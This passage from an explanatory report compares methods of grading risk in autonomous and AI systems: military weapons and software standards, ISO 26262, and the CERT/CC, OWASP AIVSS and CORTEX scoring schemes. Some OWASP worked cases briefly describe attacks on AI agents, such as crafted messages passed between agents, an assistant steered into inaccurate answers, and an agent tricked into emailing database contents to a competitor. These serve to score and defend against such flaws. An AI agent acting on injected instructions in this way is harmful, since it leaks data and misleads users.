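The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead recommended in May 2021 that unpredictable autonomous weapons "should be expressly ruled out". These are weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's argument is based on the laws of war, which forbid weapons that users can't direct at a specific military target or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) compares the use of a weapon to "blind firing" if nobody can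 understand, predict or explain the weapon's output.

Commanders have to judge whether every possible strike would be lawful before they activate an autonomous weapon, because afterwards it chooses its own targets. According to the ICRC, people can predict the behaviour of complex swarms only as probabilities that depend on the conditions the swarm is expected to meet. The ICRC doubts that these probabilities would let a commander anticipate the effects well enough, and concludes that such weapons would probably be unlawful by nature if they use machine learning.

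The objection to a swarm that learns is mainly about untested conditions and unexplained behaviour, and much less about variation between one use and the next. Artillery shells also scatter, so variation alone can't be the problem. Gunners choose where to aim and know how widely the shells spread, but the estimated probabilities for a swarm that learns may be wrong if the battlefield differs from the one the designers expected.

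Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban would still need someone to decide how much is enough. The ICRC's wording supports this point, because the ICRC asks for effects that users can predict "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Both approaches therefore need a way to grade predictability, but they differ over what to do with a weapon that gets a low grade. The ICRC would ban it whatever the military benefit. Blanchard and colleagues would weigh that benefit against the damage the weapon might do to legal and ethical principles, though they decline to put numbers on either.

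The ICRC's 2021 proposal would have banned weapons with unpredictable effects, so it might have allowed a drone that flies erratically but can't harm anyone. The 2026 paper's final list of proposed rules also requires that users can understand, predict and explain how the weapon functions, and the same drone could fail that requirement.

Governments have moved closer to the narrower test. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts working under a UN weapons convention, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also calls for realistic testing, but doesn't require anyone to be able to explain each result. The draft isn't binding, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a Geneva conference ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep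 working on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

### A higher score or a wider range

Moving a poorly understood risk up by one column treats unpredictability as a factor that raises the risk. Blanchard and colleagues also mention the alternative of replacing the columns with a continuous scale and drawing a range around each estimate. Poor knowledge then widens the range without raising the estimate.

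The two methods can rank systems differently. Suppose an army base is choosing between two uncrewed delivery vehicles whose collisions would be equally severe. Vehicle A has driven 1,000 test routes and vehicle B only 50. The assessors' scheme multiplies the estimate by 1.5 when knowledge is weak.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in testing | 40 in 1,000 routes | 1 in 50 routes |
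| Estimated chance of a collision per route | 4% | 2% |
| Background knowledge | Strong | Weak |
| Estimate after adjustment for weak knowledge | 4% | 3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.9% to 5.4% | 0.05% to 10.6% |

With the adjustment, A looks riskier. If the assessors instead compare the upper ends of the ranges, B looks about twice as risky.

The adjusted ranking depends on the multiplier, which has no basis in the test results. Doubling B's estimate would produce a tie, and tripling it would put B above A. Moving B up a column in Blanchard and colleagues' matrix would have an even larger effect. If a collision counts as Serious, both vehicles start as Negligible and the move makes B High, even though the upper end of B's range is well inside the first column.

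A range avoids the arbitrary multiplier but doesn't produce a single ranking. By their best estimates, A is riskier than B. That comparison may be good enough for minor collisions, where the losses average out over many trips. For irreversible harm, comparing the upper ends of the ranges is more cautious, but doing so for every decision would push the least-tested systems to the top of the risk ranking.

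The calculated range can also be too narrow, because it accounts only for chance variation in the number of collisions on routes like those tested. If B's 50 routes were all dry, the range doesn't cover snow, so the assessors have to widen it by judgement or restrict the vehicle to dry roads.

A range also shows how much further testing could help. If B drove another 950 routes and had 20 collisions in total, its range would shrink to between 1.2% and 3.1%. B would then be the safer choice by either its best estimate or the upper end of its range, at least on the kinds of roads where it had been driving.

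## Combining the factors in a lookup table

An assessor who has rated severity, autonomy, the time left to intervene and predictability can turn those ratings into a decision with a table that lists the result for every combination in advance, as MATRA does for attackers and safeguards. Weapons engineers and car makers have long used such tables to decide how thoroughly to test software, and both include people's ability to intervene as a factor.

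### Control instead of probability

Because software lacks failure statistics, the Department of Defense has assessors place each software function in one of five control categories under MIL-STD-882E.

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of someone detecting a fault and stepping in before harm occurs |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
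| 3 Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards for each hazard |
| 4 Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid harm |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information |

Engineers can answer these questions from the design. They ask what would stop a software failure from causing an accident, rather than estimating how often the software will fail. Slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, quote a military handbook that takes a similar approach to fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. In these trees, engineers set the probability of failure to 1 for any software that nobody has analysed.

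The control category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do. At index 1, they must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and also the design analysis at index 3. At index 4 they only have to run safety tests, and at index 5 they don't have to do any of this work.

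The table looks like a risk matrix, but the Department of Defense stresses that it doesn't measure risk. An index of 1 means that the software needs the most scrutiny, not that the design is unacceptable. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, for example, would probably belong in category 1 and need the most testing, but nobody would call it dangerous just because it acts alone.

The programme assesses risk after assigning the index. If the developers skip the required work, the software's behaviour remains unknown, so the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager then either pays for the work or seeks formal acceptance of the risk.

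If the work uncovers a defect, an optional appendix suggests counting the safeguards that remain. For a defect that could lead to Catastrophic or Critical harm, the risk is High if no independent safeguard remains, Serious if one does, Medium if two do and Low if three do. A human action can count as one of these safeguards. Counting is simple, but an operator who catches 99% of problems counts the same as one who catches about 14%, the rate for Anthropic's testers.

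### The wait for an AI edition

MIL-STD-882E has no specific rules for machine learning, as a speaker at an NDIA event pointed out in 2023. DeLuca and Vega described a plan to publish a new edition, 882F, in increments if the Pentagon decided to keep the standard, followed by an edition G. 882E was still in use in 2026, when the Air Force cited it in a safety supplement dated 1 May, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026).

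Army engineers had already started adapting the method. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg, 2022) describes plans to define levels of autonomy, a criticality index and testing tasks specifically for AI. The standard's existing testing tasks suit neural networks poorly. Index 1, the most demanding level, differs from index 2 only in requiring analysis of the code. But a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on millions or billions of learned numbers, so reading the code that runs it reveals little about when it will fail.

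*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) listed AI among the topics for 882F. Mutuel's office, which certifies the safety of Army aircraft and missiles, was also rewriting its own rules, including the criteria for control categories. The office distinguishes AI decisions that a person can override from those that nobody can, and it expected to receive fielding requests only for the first kind. It also recommends a method of analysis that covers timing, in which analysts ask what would happen if each command in the system were missing, wrong, too early, too late, or stopped too soon.

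The Department of Defense has published other guidance in the meantime, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025. Its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), published that July, matches types of attack on AI to security controls but leaves each defence organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January 2026 that the AI assurance web page of the department's AI office still read "coming soon".

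### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Car makers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers describe a fault in a particular driving situation, such as a car braking by itself on a motorway, and give it three ratings.

| Rating | Severity | Exposure: share of driving time spent in the situation | Controllability: share of people who can avoid the harm |
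|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically none | Practically everyone |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% | 90% to 99% |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | 1% to 10% | Under 90% |
| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% | (not used) |

A higher controllability rating means that the situation is harder to control. The person controlling it is usually the driver, but can also be someone else on the road, such as a pedestrian who could jump aside.

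Like the military standard, ISO 26262 leaves out the likelihood of the fault itself. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The ratings determine how rigorously engineers must work to prevent the fault or limit its effects.

The percentages are hard to prove. If 20 test drivers all avoid a crash, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that at least 86% of drivers would do so. To show with the same confidence that at least 90% would, the manufacturer needs 29 test drivers who all avoid a crash, and to show 99% it needs 299. A controllability rating of 1 therefore often rests on judgement.

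#### A table that adds

The three ratings have 36 possible combinations, excluding zeros. A table in ISO 26262 assigns each combination either to ordinary quality management or to one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Adding the three ratings reproduces the table.

| Sum of the three ratings | Result | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
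| 3 to 6 | Ordinary quality management | 18 |
| 7 | Level A | 8 |
| 8 | Level B | 6 |
| 9 | Level C | 3 |
| 10 | Level D | 1 |

For example, a fault might be able to kill (3), in a situation that makes up more than 10% of driving time (4), and fewer than 90% of drivers could control it (3). These ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. Lowering any one of them by one step gives level C.

Adding ordinal ratings is usually hard to justify, but it is partly justified here because most of the steps in exposure and controllability are roughly tenfold. Exposure goes from under 1% to under 10% and then higher, and the share of drivers who fail goes from at most 1% to at most 10% and then higher. Adding the two ratings is therefore roughly equivalent to multiplying the two quantities, so the sum roughly tracks the chance that the car is in the dangerous situation and the driver can't cope. Severity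 has no such basis. In the table, the step from severe to possibly fatal injuries counts the same as a tenfold increase in exposure, which is a value judgement.

Adding the ratings can give the wrong level when one of them is 0. For example, a potentially fatal fault that arises in a common situation, but that practically everyone can control, would add up to 7, or level A. Under ISO 26262, however, a fault with a 0 in any of the three ratings needs no integrity level, whatever the other two are.

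*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes combining the two standards by using the car standard on military projects. It criticizes the military standard for giving little detail on how safeguards should vary with risk.

### A water utility in both tables

Suppose a water utility lets an AI controller set the chlorine dose at a treatment works. A fault could raise the dose enough to put several people in hospital, though the assessors don't expect any deaths. A separate sensor sounds an alarm if the water leaving the works contains too much chlorine. The water then takes 40 minutes to pass through a storage tank, and an operator can close a valve to keep it from reaching homes. The operators respond as quickly as the employees in the payments example, with a median of 6 minutes and the same spread.

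In the military table, the severity is Critical. The controller acts by itself, but the alarm leaves time for someone to step in, so the controller belongs in category 2. Together, the severity and category give a criticality index of 2.

The car standard isn't meant for waterworks, but its ratings can be applied to them. The severity is 2, because the victims would probably survive. The exposure is 4, because homes draw water from the works for most of the day. About 99.1% of responses come in time, so the controllability is 1. The sum is 7, which gives level A.

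Now suppose the utility takes the tank out of service for repairs, and the water reaches the first homes 2 minutes after the alarm. The table also shows two windows in between.

| Intervention window | Responses in time | Military category | Criticality index | Controllability rating | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 99.1% | 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 20 minutes | 93% | 2 | 2 | 2 | B |
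| 10 minutes | 74% | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 | C |
| 2 minutes | 8% | 1 | 1 | 3 | C |

Both results get worse, even though neither the AI nor the operators have changed. The car table's result changes earlier because its controllability classes have numerical limits. But its last class covers everything below 90%, so the table gives the same level whether operators stop 74% of overdoses or 8%.

The military result for the 10-minute window depends on how the assessor reads the definitions. Category 1 is for software that leaves no "possibility" of intervention, and an operator who succeeds three times out of four clearly has one. Category 2 is for software that leaves enough time to intervene, and one failure in four suggests that the time is too short. A note in the standard might have settled the question, but its wording appears to be reversed, since the stated assumption is that the "time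 available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response.

The results also depend on severity. If an overdose could kill, the criticality index would be 1 with either a 40-minute or a 2-minute window, because the first two rows of the military table are the same for Catastrophic harm. The car table would go from level B to level D when the window shrank from 40 minutes to 2. The military table's result is reasonable, since the developers of a lethal system already have to do all the work on the list. But a manager who used the index to decide whether the tank repair is safe would see no difference between the two windows.

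A small share of missed alarms can matter as much as a shorter window. If operators overlook 2% of alarms, the share of timely responses with the 40-minute window falls to 97.1%, which raises the controllability rating to 2 and the integrity level to B. If they overlook more than 10%, the controllability rating is 3 however long the window is.

The utility could instead install a valve that closes automatically when the sensor detects too much chlorine. In the military table, an independent safeguard with time to act would keep the controller in category 2 even with a 2-minute window. In ISO 26262, however, engineers rate a hazard as if the system's own safety mechanisms were absent. If the valve is part of the controller's design, the level stays at C, and the valve is one way to meet that level's requirements.

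### Five tiers for military AI

The military and car tables deal with accidents in systems that someone has already decided to build. Shanahan's *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* proposes a hierarchy that can also lead to the conclusion that a system should not be built. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The hierarchy began as a model by R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian Army general. Military, diplomatic, intelligence and legal experts from several countries then refined it in unofficial talks, and some of them presented it at an international summit in the Netherlands in February 2023.

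Assessors first decide whether a system is a weapon or supports people's decisions, then divide each group further.

| Tier | Type of system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapon with excessive risk | AI that replaces human judgement in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon |
| 2 | Permitted weapon, high risk | A self-contained, fully autonomous lethal weapon |
| 3 | Permitted weapon, medium risk | A purely defensive autonomous system |
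| 4 | Critical decision support | A generative model that plans attacks |
| 5 | Non-critical decision support | Software for personnel or finance |

To place a weapon in one of the top three tiers, assessors consider six features:

- whether it is self-contained, relies on a network for the final decision to attack, or belongs to an intelligent swarm
- whether it is lethal
- whether it is remotely controlled, semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, or fully autonomous and still learning during use
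- whether it is mainly offensive or defensive
- whether its effects are reversible
- whether it is nuclear

The hierarchy also includes predictability, reliability, how well people can explain the system, and circumstances such as urgency. It omits likelihood, so it mostly sorts systems by their characteristics and how bad a failure could be.

Weapons in the top tier are banned, and no amount of testing or military benefit can move them to a lower tier, though states could make the ban temporary. Shanahan suggests that, besides nuclear launch, the tier could include lethal weapons that learn during use and might choose unexpected targets with no possibility of human intervention. He knew of no such system in use or under development.

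Placing weapons in the rest of the hierarchy requires much more judgement. The six features can combine in 192 ways, and Shanahan places only a few of them. Two governments could put the same weapon in different tiers if one gave more weight to urgency and the other to reversibility. Shanahan calls the hierarchy imperfect and doubts that a single framework could cover every system, but hopes this one will help states agree on common terms.

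The table's most doubtful feature is that it ranks decision support below every weapon. This makes sense if a person checks the system's advice before acting on it. But people approve many bad suggestions, as the experiments with AI agents found, and a planning tool that proposes hundreds of targets could do more damage than one autonomous weapon. The military software table avoids this problem by putting software that displays information requiring immediate action by an operator in category 2, alongside software that controls equipment directly.

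Shanahan found no formal risk management system for military AI in the United States or internationally. Unlike the hierarchy, the framework for autonomous weapons by Blanchard and colleagues has a matrix for severity and probability but no fixed rule for how autonomy affects either rating.

### Decision trees for flaws in AI agents

In computer security, a draft scheme from CERT/CC combines evidence about likelihood with ratings for autonomy and predictability. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the response to software flaws. Its existing method gives each flaw a priority instead of a numerical score. Assessors answer a few questions in turn, and each answer leads down a branch of a decision tree. CISA uses its own version. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists five inputs, which include whether attackers are exploiting a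 flaw and whether they can automate the attack, but not the autonomy of the system under attack.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished table for AI, adds autonomy as a factor. Assessors judge whether attackers have exploited the flaw, how much independence and power the agent has, and how much damage it could do if compromised. The table gives a priority for each of the 27 combinations of answers.

| Known attacks | Type of agent | Contained damage | Significant damage | Critical damage |
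|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None | Specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None | Prime mover | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public demonstration | Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public demonstration | Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Public demonstration | Prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
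| Real attacks | Copilot | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Real attacks | Specialist | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Real attacks | Prime mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

Scheduled flaws can wait for regular maintenance, but out-of-cycle ones need fixing sooner. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* defines Immediate as using every available resource to fix the flaw, possibly pausing normal operations. Defer means taking no action for now.

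A copilot needs human oversight and can't run code. A specialist has significant autonomy within one area, and a prime mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems. Organisations can choose the type directly, but CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends using another 27-row table. The table combines the agent's power to act, how far it adapts to its surroundings, and its predictability (verifiable, uncertain or opaque). Assessors determine the type once for the whole system, rather than for every flaw, and repeat the assessment after major changes.

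A system's predictability can determine how urgent it is to fix a flaw. Suppose the water utility's controller has a known flaw that nobody has exploited yet. The controller acts with little supervision and adapts to its surroundings within controlled limits. If its behaviour is verifiable or uncertain, the controller counts as a specialist, and the utility should fix the flaw out of cycle. If its behaviour is opaque, the controller counts as a prime mover, and the priority becomes Immediate. The length of the intervention window doesn't affect the priority, because the table has no input for it.

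The scheme uses smaller tables because it has 12 factors with three levels each, so a single table would need 531,441 rows. *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft* (ahouseholder, 2025), which proposed the scheme in November 2025, noted that a single table would be unmanageable. Splitting it up makes the scheme usable but loses information at each stage. In the table for types of agent, 16 of the 27 combinations give "specialist", so very different agents get the same label. An opaque agent that adapts constantly to its surroundings counts as a "prime mover" even if its power to act is constrained, although CERT/CC defines a prime mover as an agent with broad autonomy.

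### Visible rules and hidden weights

A table's main advantage is that people can see the rule before they know which system it will affect. A reviewer can object to a specific cell, and a vendor can find out what would change the result. Tables can also contain vetoes, such as the zeros in ISO 26262 or Shanahan's top tier. If the scores were simply added, other factors could outweigh these vetoes.

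A veto also makes it very important to correctly assign the rating that triggers it. In the military table, software in category 5 needs no safety analysis, however severe the possible harm. If an assessor wrongly decides that a program supplies no safety information, it may never be reviewed again.

Tables are also coarse. If the share of operators who respond in time falls from 90.1% to 89.9%, the integrity level rises one step, while a fall from 74% to 8% leaves it unchanged. Extra levels would make the steps smaller, but the table grows quickly. With five levels instead of three for each of CERT/CC's 12 factors, a full table would have more than 244 million rows.

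People also have to fill in the cells, and they may reasonably disagree. CERT/CC tells teams to adjust the priorities to their own appetite for risk, so two teams can agree on every rating for a flaw and still give it different priorities. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) likewise point out in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that two space missions may tolerate different risks. The Department of Defense is stricter, because programmes need formal approval to change its software table, and the new version should require at least as much analysis and testing as the original.

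The judgements in a table can be hard to see even when every cell is public. The following points reproduce all 27 priorities in CERT/CC's main table:

| Factor | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Type of agent | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Possible damage | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A total of 0 gives Defer, 2 to 5 gives Scheduled, 6 to 10 gives Out-of-cycle and 11 or more gives Immediate. Other sets of points would also work, but all of them must add more points for going from a public demonstration to real attacks than for going from no known attacks to a demonstration. This may be sensible for ordinary software, where many demonstrated flaws never lead to attacks. It is riskier for AI agents if an attacker needs little more than a well-written email to turn a demonstration into an attack.

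## Combining the factors in a formula

The points that reproduce CERT/CC's table are in effect a small formula, because assessors could add three numbers and look up the total. Other schemes use only a formula. A formula handles ten factors as easily as three, and its score can change by a tenth of a point where a table would jump a whole level. But its designers can't correct a single bad result by changing a cell, so they need one rule that gives sensible results for every combination of ratings.

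Three recent schemes for scoring AI risk combine their factors differently. AIVSS, for AI agents, starts with the severity score of a flaw and adds a fraction of the gap between that score and the maximum. CORTEX takes a weighted sum of six factors. The Degree of Autonomy score, for agents in finance, mainly multiplies impact by autonomy.

### Ten factors on top of CVSS

AIVSS comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The project's team is also working on decision trees for AI agents that follow CERT/CC's SSVC method, for assessors to use together with the scores. Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

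Assessors take a flaw's CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10, and rate the agent on ten factors. They score each factor 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present.

| Factor | Rating of 0 | Rating of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as control of a database |
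| Natural language | Takes only structured inputs | Prompts directly drive its plans and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Complete records of its decisions | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Memory | None | Lasts from one session to the next |
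| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles while running |
| Other agents | Works alone | Belongs to a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its tools or write and run code |

The calculation has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

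The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores use the CVSS bands, in which Medium starts at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

In one of OWASP's worked cases, an attacker sends a crafted message to a company's customer-service agent, which passes it on to other agents, and those agents then fail. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, which is 2.9 points below the maximum of 10. Six of the ten factors score 1 and the other four score 0.5, for a total of 8 out of 10, or 0.8. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the formula adds 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25 points to the CVSS score. Safeguards are weak, so they don't reduce the result, and the final score is 9.35, which rounds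 to 9.4 and counts as Critical.

The table shows how the score responds to one change at a time.

| Change to the case | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | Critical |
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | 9.4 | Critical |
| Autonomy falls from 1 to 0 | 9.1 | Critical |
| No known exploit | 8.3 | High |
| Partial safeguards | 7.8 | High |
| All ten factors fall to 0 | 7.1 | High |
| Strong safeguards | 6.3 | Medium |

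Requiring a person to approve every action lowers the score by only 0.3. Autonomy can add at most a tenth of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it matters least for the most severe flaws. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, the same requirement lowers the score by less than 0.1. A reduction this small might be right for an approval step as weak as the one in Anthropic's experiment, but it would be far too small for a good one.

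The formula also weights the ten factors equally, so taking instructions in ordinary language adds as much to the score as acting without approval. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each type of flaw, but the formula doesn't use this list. For failures that spread between agents, those factors are autonomy, links to other agents, non-determinism and opacity.

Some factors barely distinguish one agent from another. Opacity scores 1 in all ten worked cases, and autonomy scores 1 in nine. The factor sums range only from 6.5 to 9.5, so the formula adds a large share of the gap between each case's CVSS score and the maximum of 10. By CVSS alone, three cases are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High.

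High scores are expected because these cases illustrate what the project considers the core risks of AI agents. But OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so seven of the ten cases are tied. The uplift changes the order of only one pair of the worked cases, both rated Critical, although OWASP says it can significantly change the order of findings.

The factors can also count something that the CVSS score already includes. In another worked example, an attacker tricks an agent that is connected to a company's internal development tools. That connection raises the CVSS score, because CVSS counts harm to other systems, and it also gives the agent the maximum score for both tools and links to other agents.

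### Why averaging failed

Version 0.5 of AIVSS used a simpler formula. Assessors added up the ten factors, averaged the total with the CVSS score and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. OWASP weighted the two scores equally because it considered the flaw and the agent's design equally important, and because it wanted to avoid complex weights that were hard to explain.

An average lies between its two inputs, so even a high factor sum could lower a severe flaw's score. In version 0.5's own cases, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 8.5 scored only 8.7, and one with a CVSS score of 8.7 and a factor sum of 7.0 scored 7.6. The same flaw could therefore score lower in a highly autonomous agent than in ordinary software.

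Version 0.8 doesn't say outright why it dropped the average, but its example makes the reason fairly clear. A flaw that lets attackers send their own commands to a database has a CVSS score of 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. OWASP argues that the same flaw should be Critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. With the usual multiplier of 0.97, version 0.5 would score this flaw 8.7 even if all ten factors were 1, which is too low to be Critical. In version 0.8, a factor sum of 5 is enough to make it Critical.

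The new formula has trouble at the low end of the scale. In the mildest worked example, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant has no relevant tools and the CVSS score is only 2.1, but a factor sum of 6.5 raises the score to 7.1, which is rated High. For such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw.

If the developers fixed the flaw and its CVSS score fell to 0, the formula would still give 6.3, because it treats the agent's design as a risk in its own right. The score of a nearly harmless flaw therefore mostly reflects the agent's design. This differs from OWASP's description of an agent's capabilities as a "force multiplier", since multiplying a score of 0 would still give 0.

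### Where the AIVSS constants come from

The multiplier of 0.97 dates from version 0.5, where it stood for a flaw with a working exploit that attackers have not yet widely adopted. OWASP now argues that it should stay so close to 1 because, for AI agents, a demonstration is almost as dangerous as an attack. Many exploits are just text, and attackers can use other AI agents to turn a published description into a working attack.

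CERT/CC's table implies the opposite, so the first public demonstration of a flaw would change its priority by different amounts under the two schemes. OWASP also suggested 0.91 for flaws with no known exploit before settling on 0.50, and version 0.8 does not explain the choice of 0.50.

The lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, reflects a judgement that no safeguard can remove all the risk that an agent's capabilities add, because the agent's behaviour isn't fully predictable. OWASP calls the value a "provisional anchor" that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. Assessors should use 1.00 unless they can show that the safeguards are effective.

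The factor is meant to limit how much safeguards can lower a score, but it also limits how high a score can go. The highest possible score before mitigation is 10, so a finding with strong safeguards can score at most 6.7, which is Medium. With partial safeguards the maximum is 8.3, so only findings with weak or absent safeguards can be Critical.

This undercuts the claim that the CVSS score is the "baseline risk floor". With strong safeguards, any flaw with a CVSS score above 6.7 must have an AIVSS score lower than its CVSS score. For example, the flaw in the agent connected to development tools has a CVSS score of 9.4, because an attacker could take over both the agent's computer and other internal systems. Strong safeguards reduce its AIVSS score to 6.6.

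Scoring a flaw below its CVSS value can be reasonable, because a CVSS base score leaves out an organisation's own safeguards. But a company that holds back releases only for High or Critical findings would let through every flaw with strong safeguards, however much harm the flaw could cause if those safeguards failed. Applying the mitigation factor only to the uplift would keep the score from falling below the CVSS value. With strong safeguards, the customer-service case would then score 7.1 + 0.67 × 2.25 = 8.6 instead of 6.3.

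One of the worked cases is an AI agent that controls a city's water treatment, with a CVSS score of 6.9 and a factor sum of 7.5. Under the current AIVSS formula, the choice between weak and strong safeguards moves its final score by 3.1 points, while all ten factors together move it by 2.3. The safeguards rating is also the only place where an assessor could account for the time available to intervene. An assessor might call the safeguards strong and give a score of 6.1 if operators had 40 minutes to stop a harmful action, but call them weak and give 9.2 if operators had 2 minutes. AIVSS has no rule for how much time would make the safeguards strong or weak.

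### CORTEX and its weights

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, into 29 groups of failures. It rates the likelihood of each group from 0 to 5 by how often it appeared, and the impact on a similar scale by the kind of harm, who was exposed and the legal consequences.

They then converted the two ratings, L and I, into a number between 0 and 1:

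U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)

The composite score is a weighted sum of U and five modifiers, also between 0 and 1. The last column shows the values for a general-purpose chatbot open to the public.

| Factor | Weight | What it measures | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.35 | Likelihood and impact | 0 to 0.95 |
| Context | 0.15 | Sensitivity of the use, such as work with children or patients | 0.70 |
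| Governance | 0.15 | Level of oversight by regulators or the organisation | 0.75 |
| Technical exposure | 0.10 | Openness to attack and instability | 0.60 |
| Environment | 0.10 | How widely people can reach the system | 0.70 |
| Residual risk | 0.15 | Risk left after safeguards | 0.60 |

Muhammad and colleagues chose the weights themselves rather than deriving them from the incident data. They gave the largest weight to U so that likelihood and impact would matter most. They gave governance and residual risk 0.15 each to reflect regulatory scrutiny and the failure of safeguards. These weights are for public systems that aren't critical to safety, and the researchers left weights for health care and infrastructure to later work. Organisations can also choose their own.

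The formula does not include autonomy as a factor, and it counts human oversight only as one of several safeguards that lower residual risk. Residual risk normally ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 for general-purpose AI. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0.4 lowers the composite score by 0.045.

The five modifiers add about 0.44 to the chatbot's score for every group of failures. The scores therefore range from 0.438, for failures with a likelihood of 0, to 0.770, for discriminatory outcomes, which have the highest possible likelihood and impact. CORTEX calls scores of 0.85 or more Critical and scores below 0.30 Minimal, so no failure of this chatbot could receive either rating.

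Because the modifiers add the same amount to each group, the 29 groups rank as they would if an assessor had only multiplied likelihood by impact. The modifiers matter only when an assessor compares different systems, where they can outweigh a failure's likelihood and impact. For facial recognition in public places, they add up to 0.595. A failure with a likelihood of 0 in that system gets the same score as a chatbot's breach of privacy law, which has an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1.

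The curve for U flattens as the product of likelihood and impact rises, although Muhammad and colleagues say it makes the worst combinations "escalate disproportionately". Raising the product from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

The governance modifier also combines how closely regulators should watch a use with how well an organisation manages it. Uses that the law treats as high-risk get a high value, but so do organisations with externally audited controls. If a company improved its controls enough to raise the value from 0.75 to 0.95, each of its risk scores would rise by 0.03. Its supply-chain risk would go from 0.682 (Moderate) to 0.712 (High).

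### What the CORTEX simulation tested

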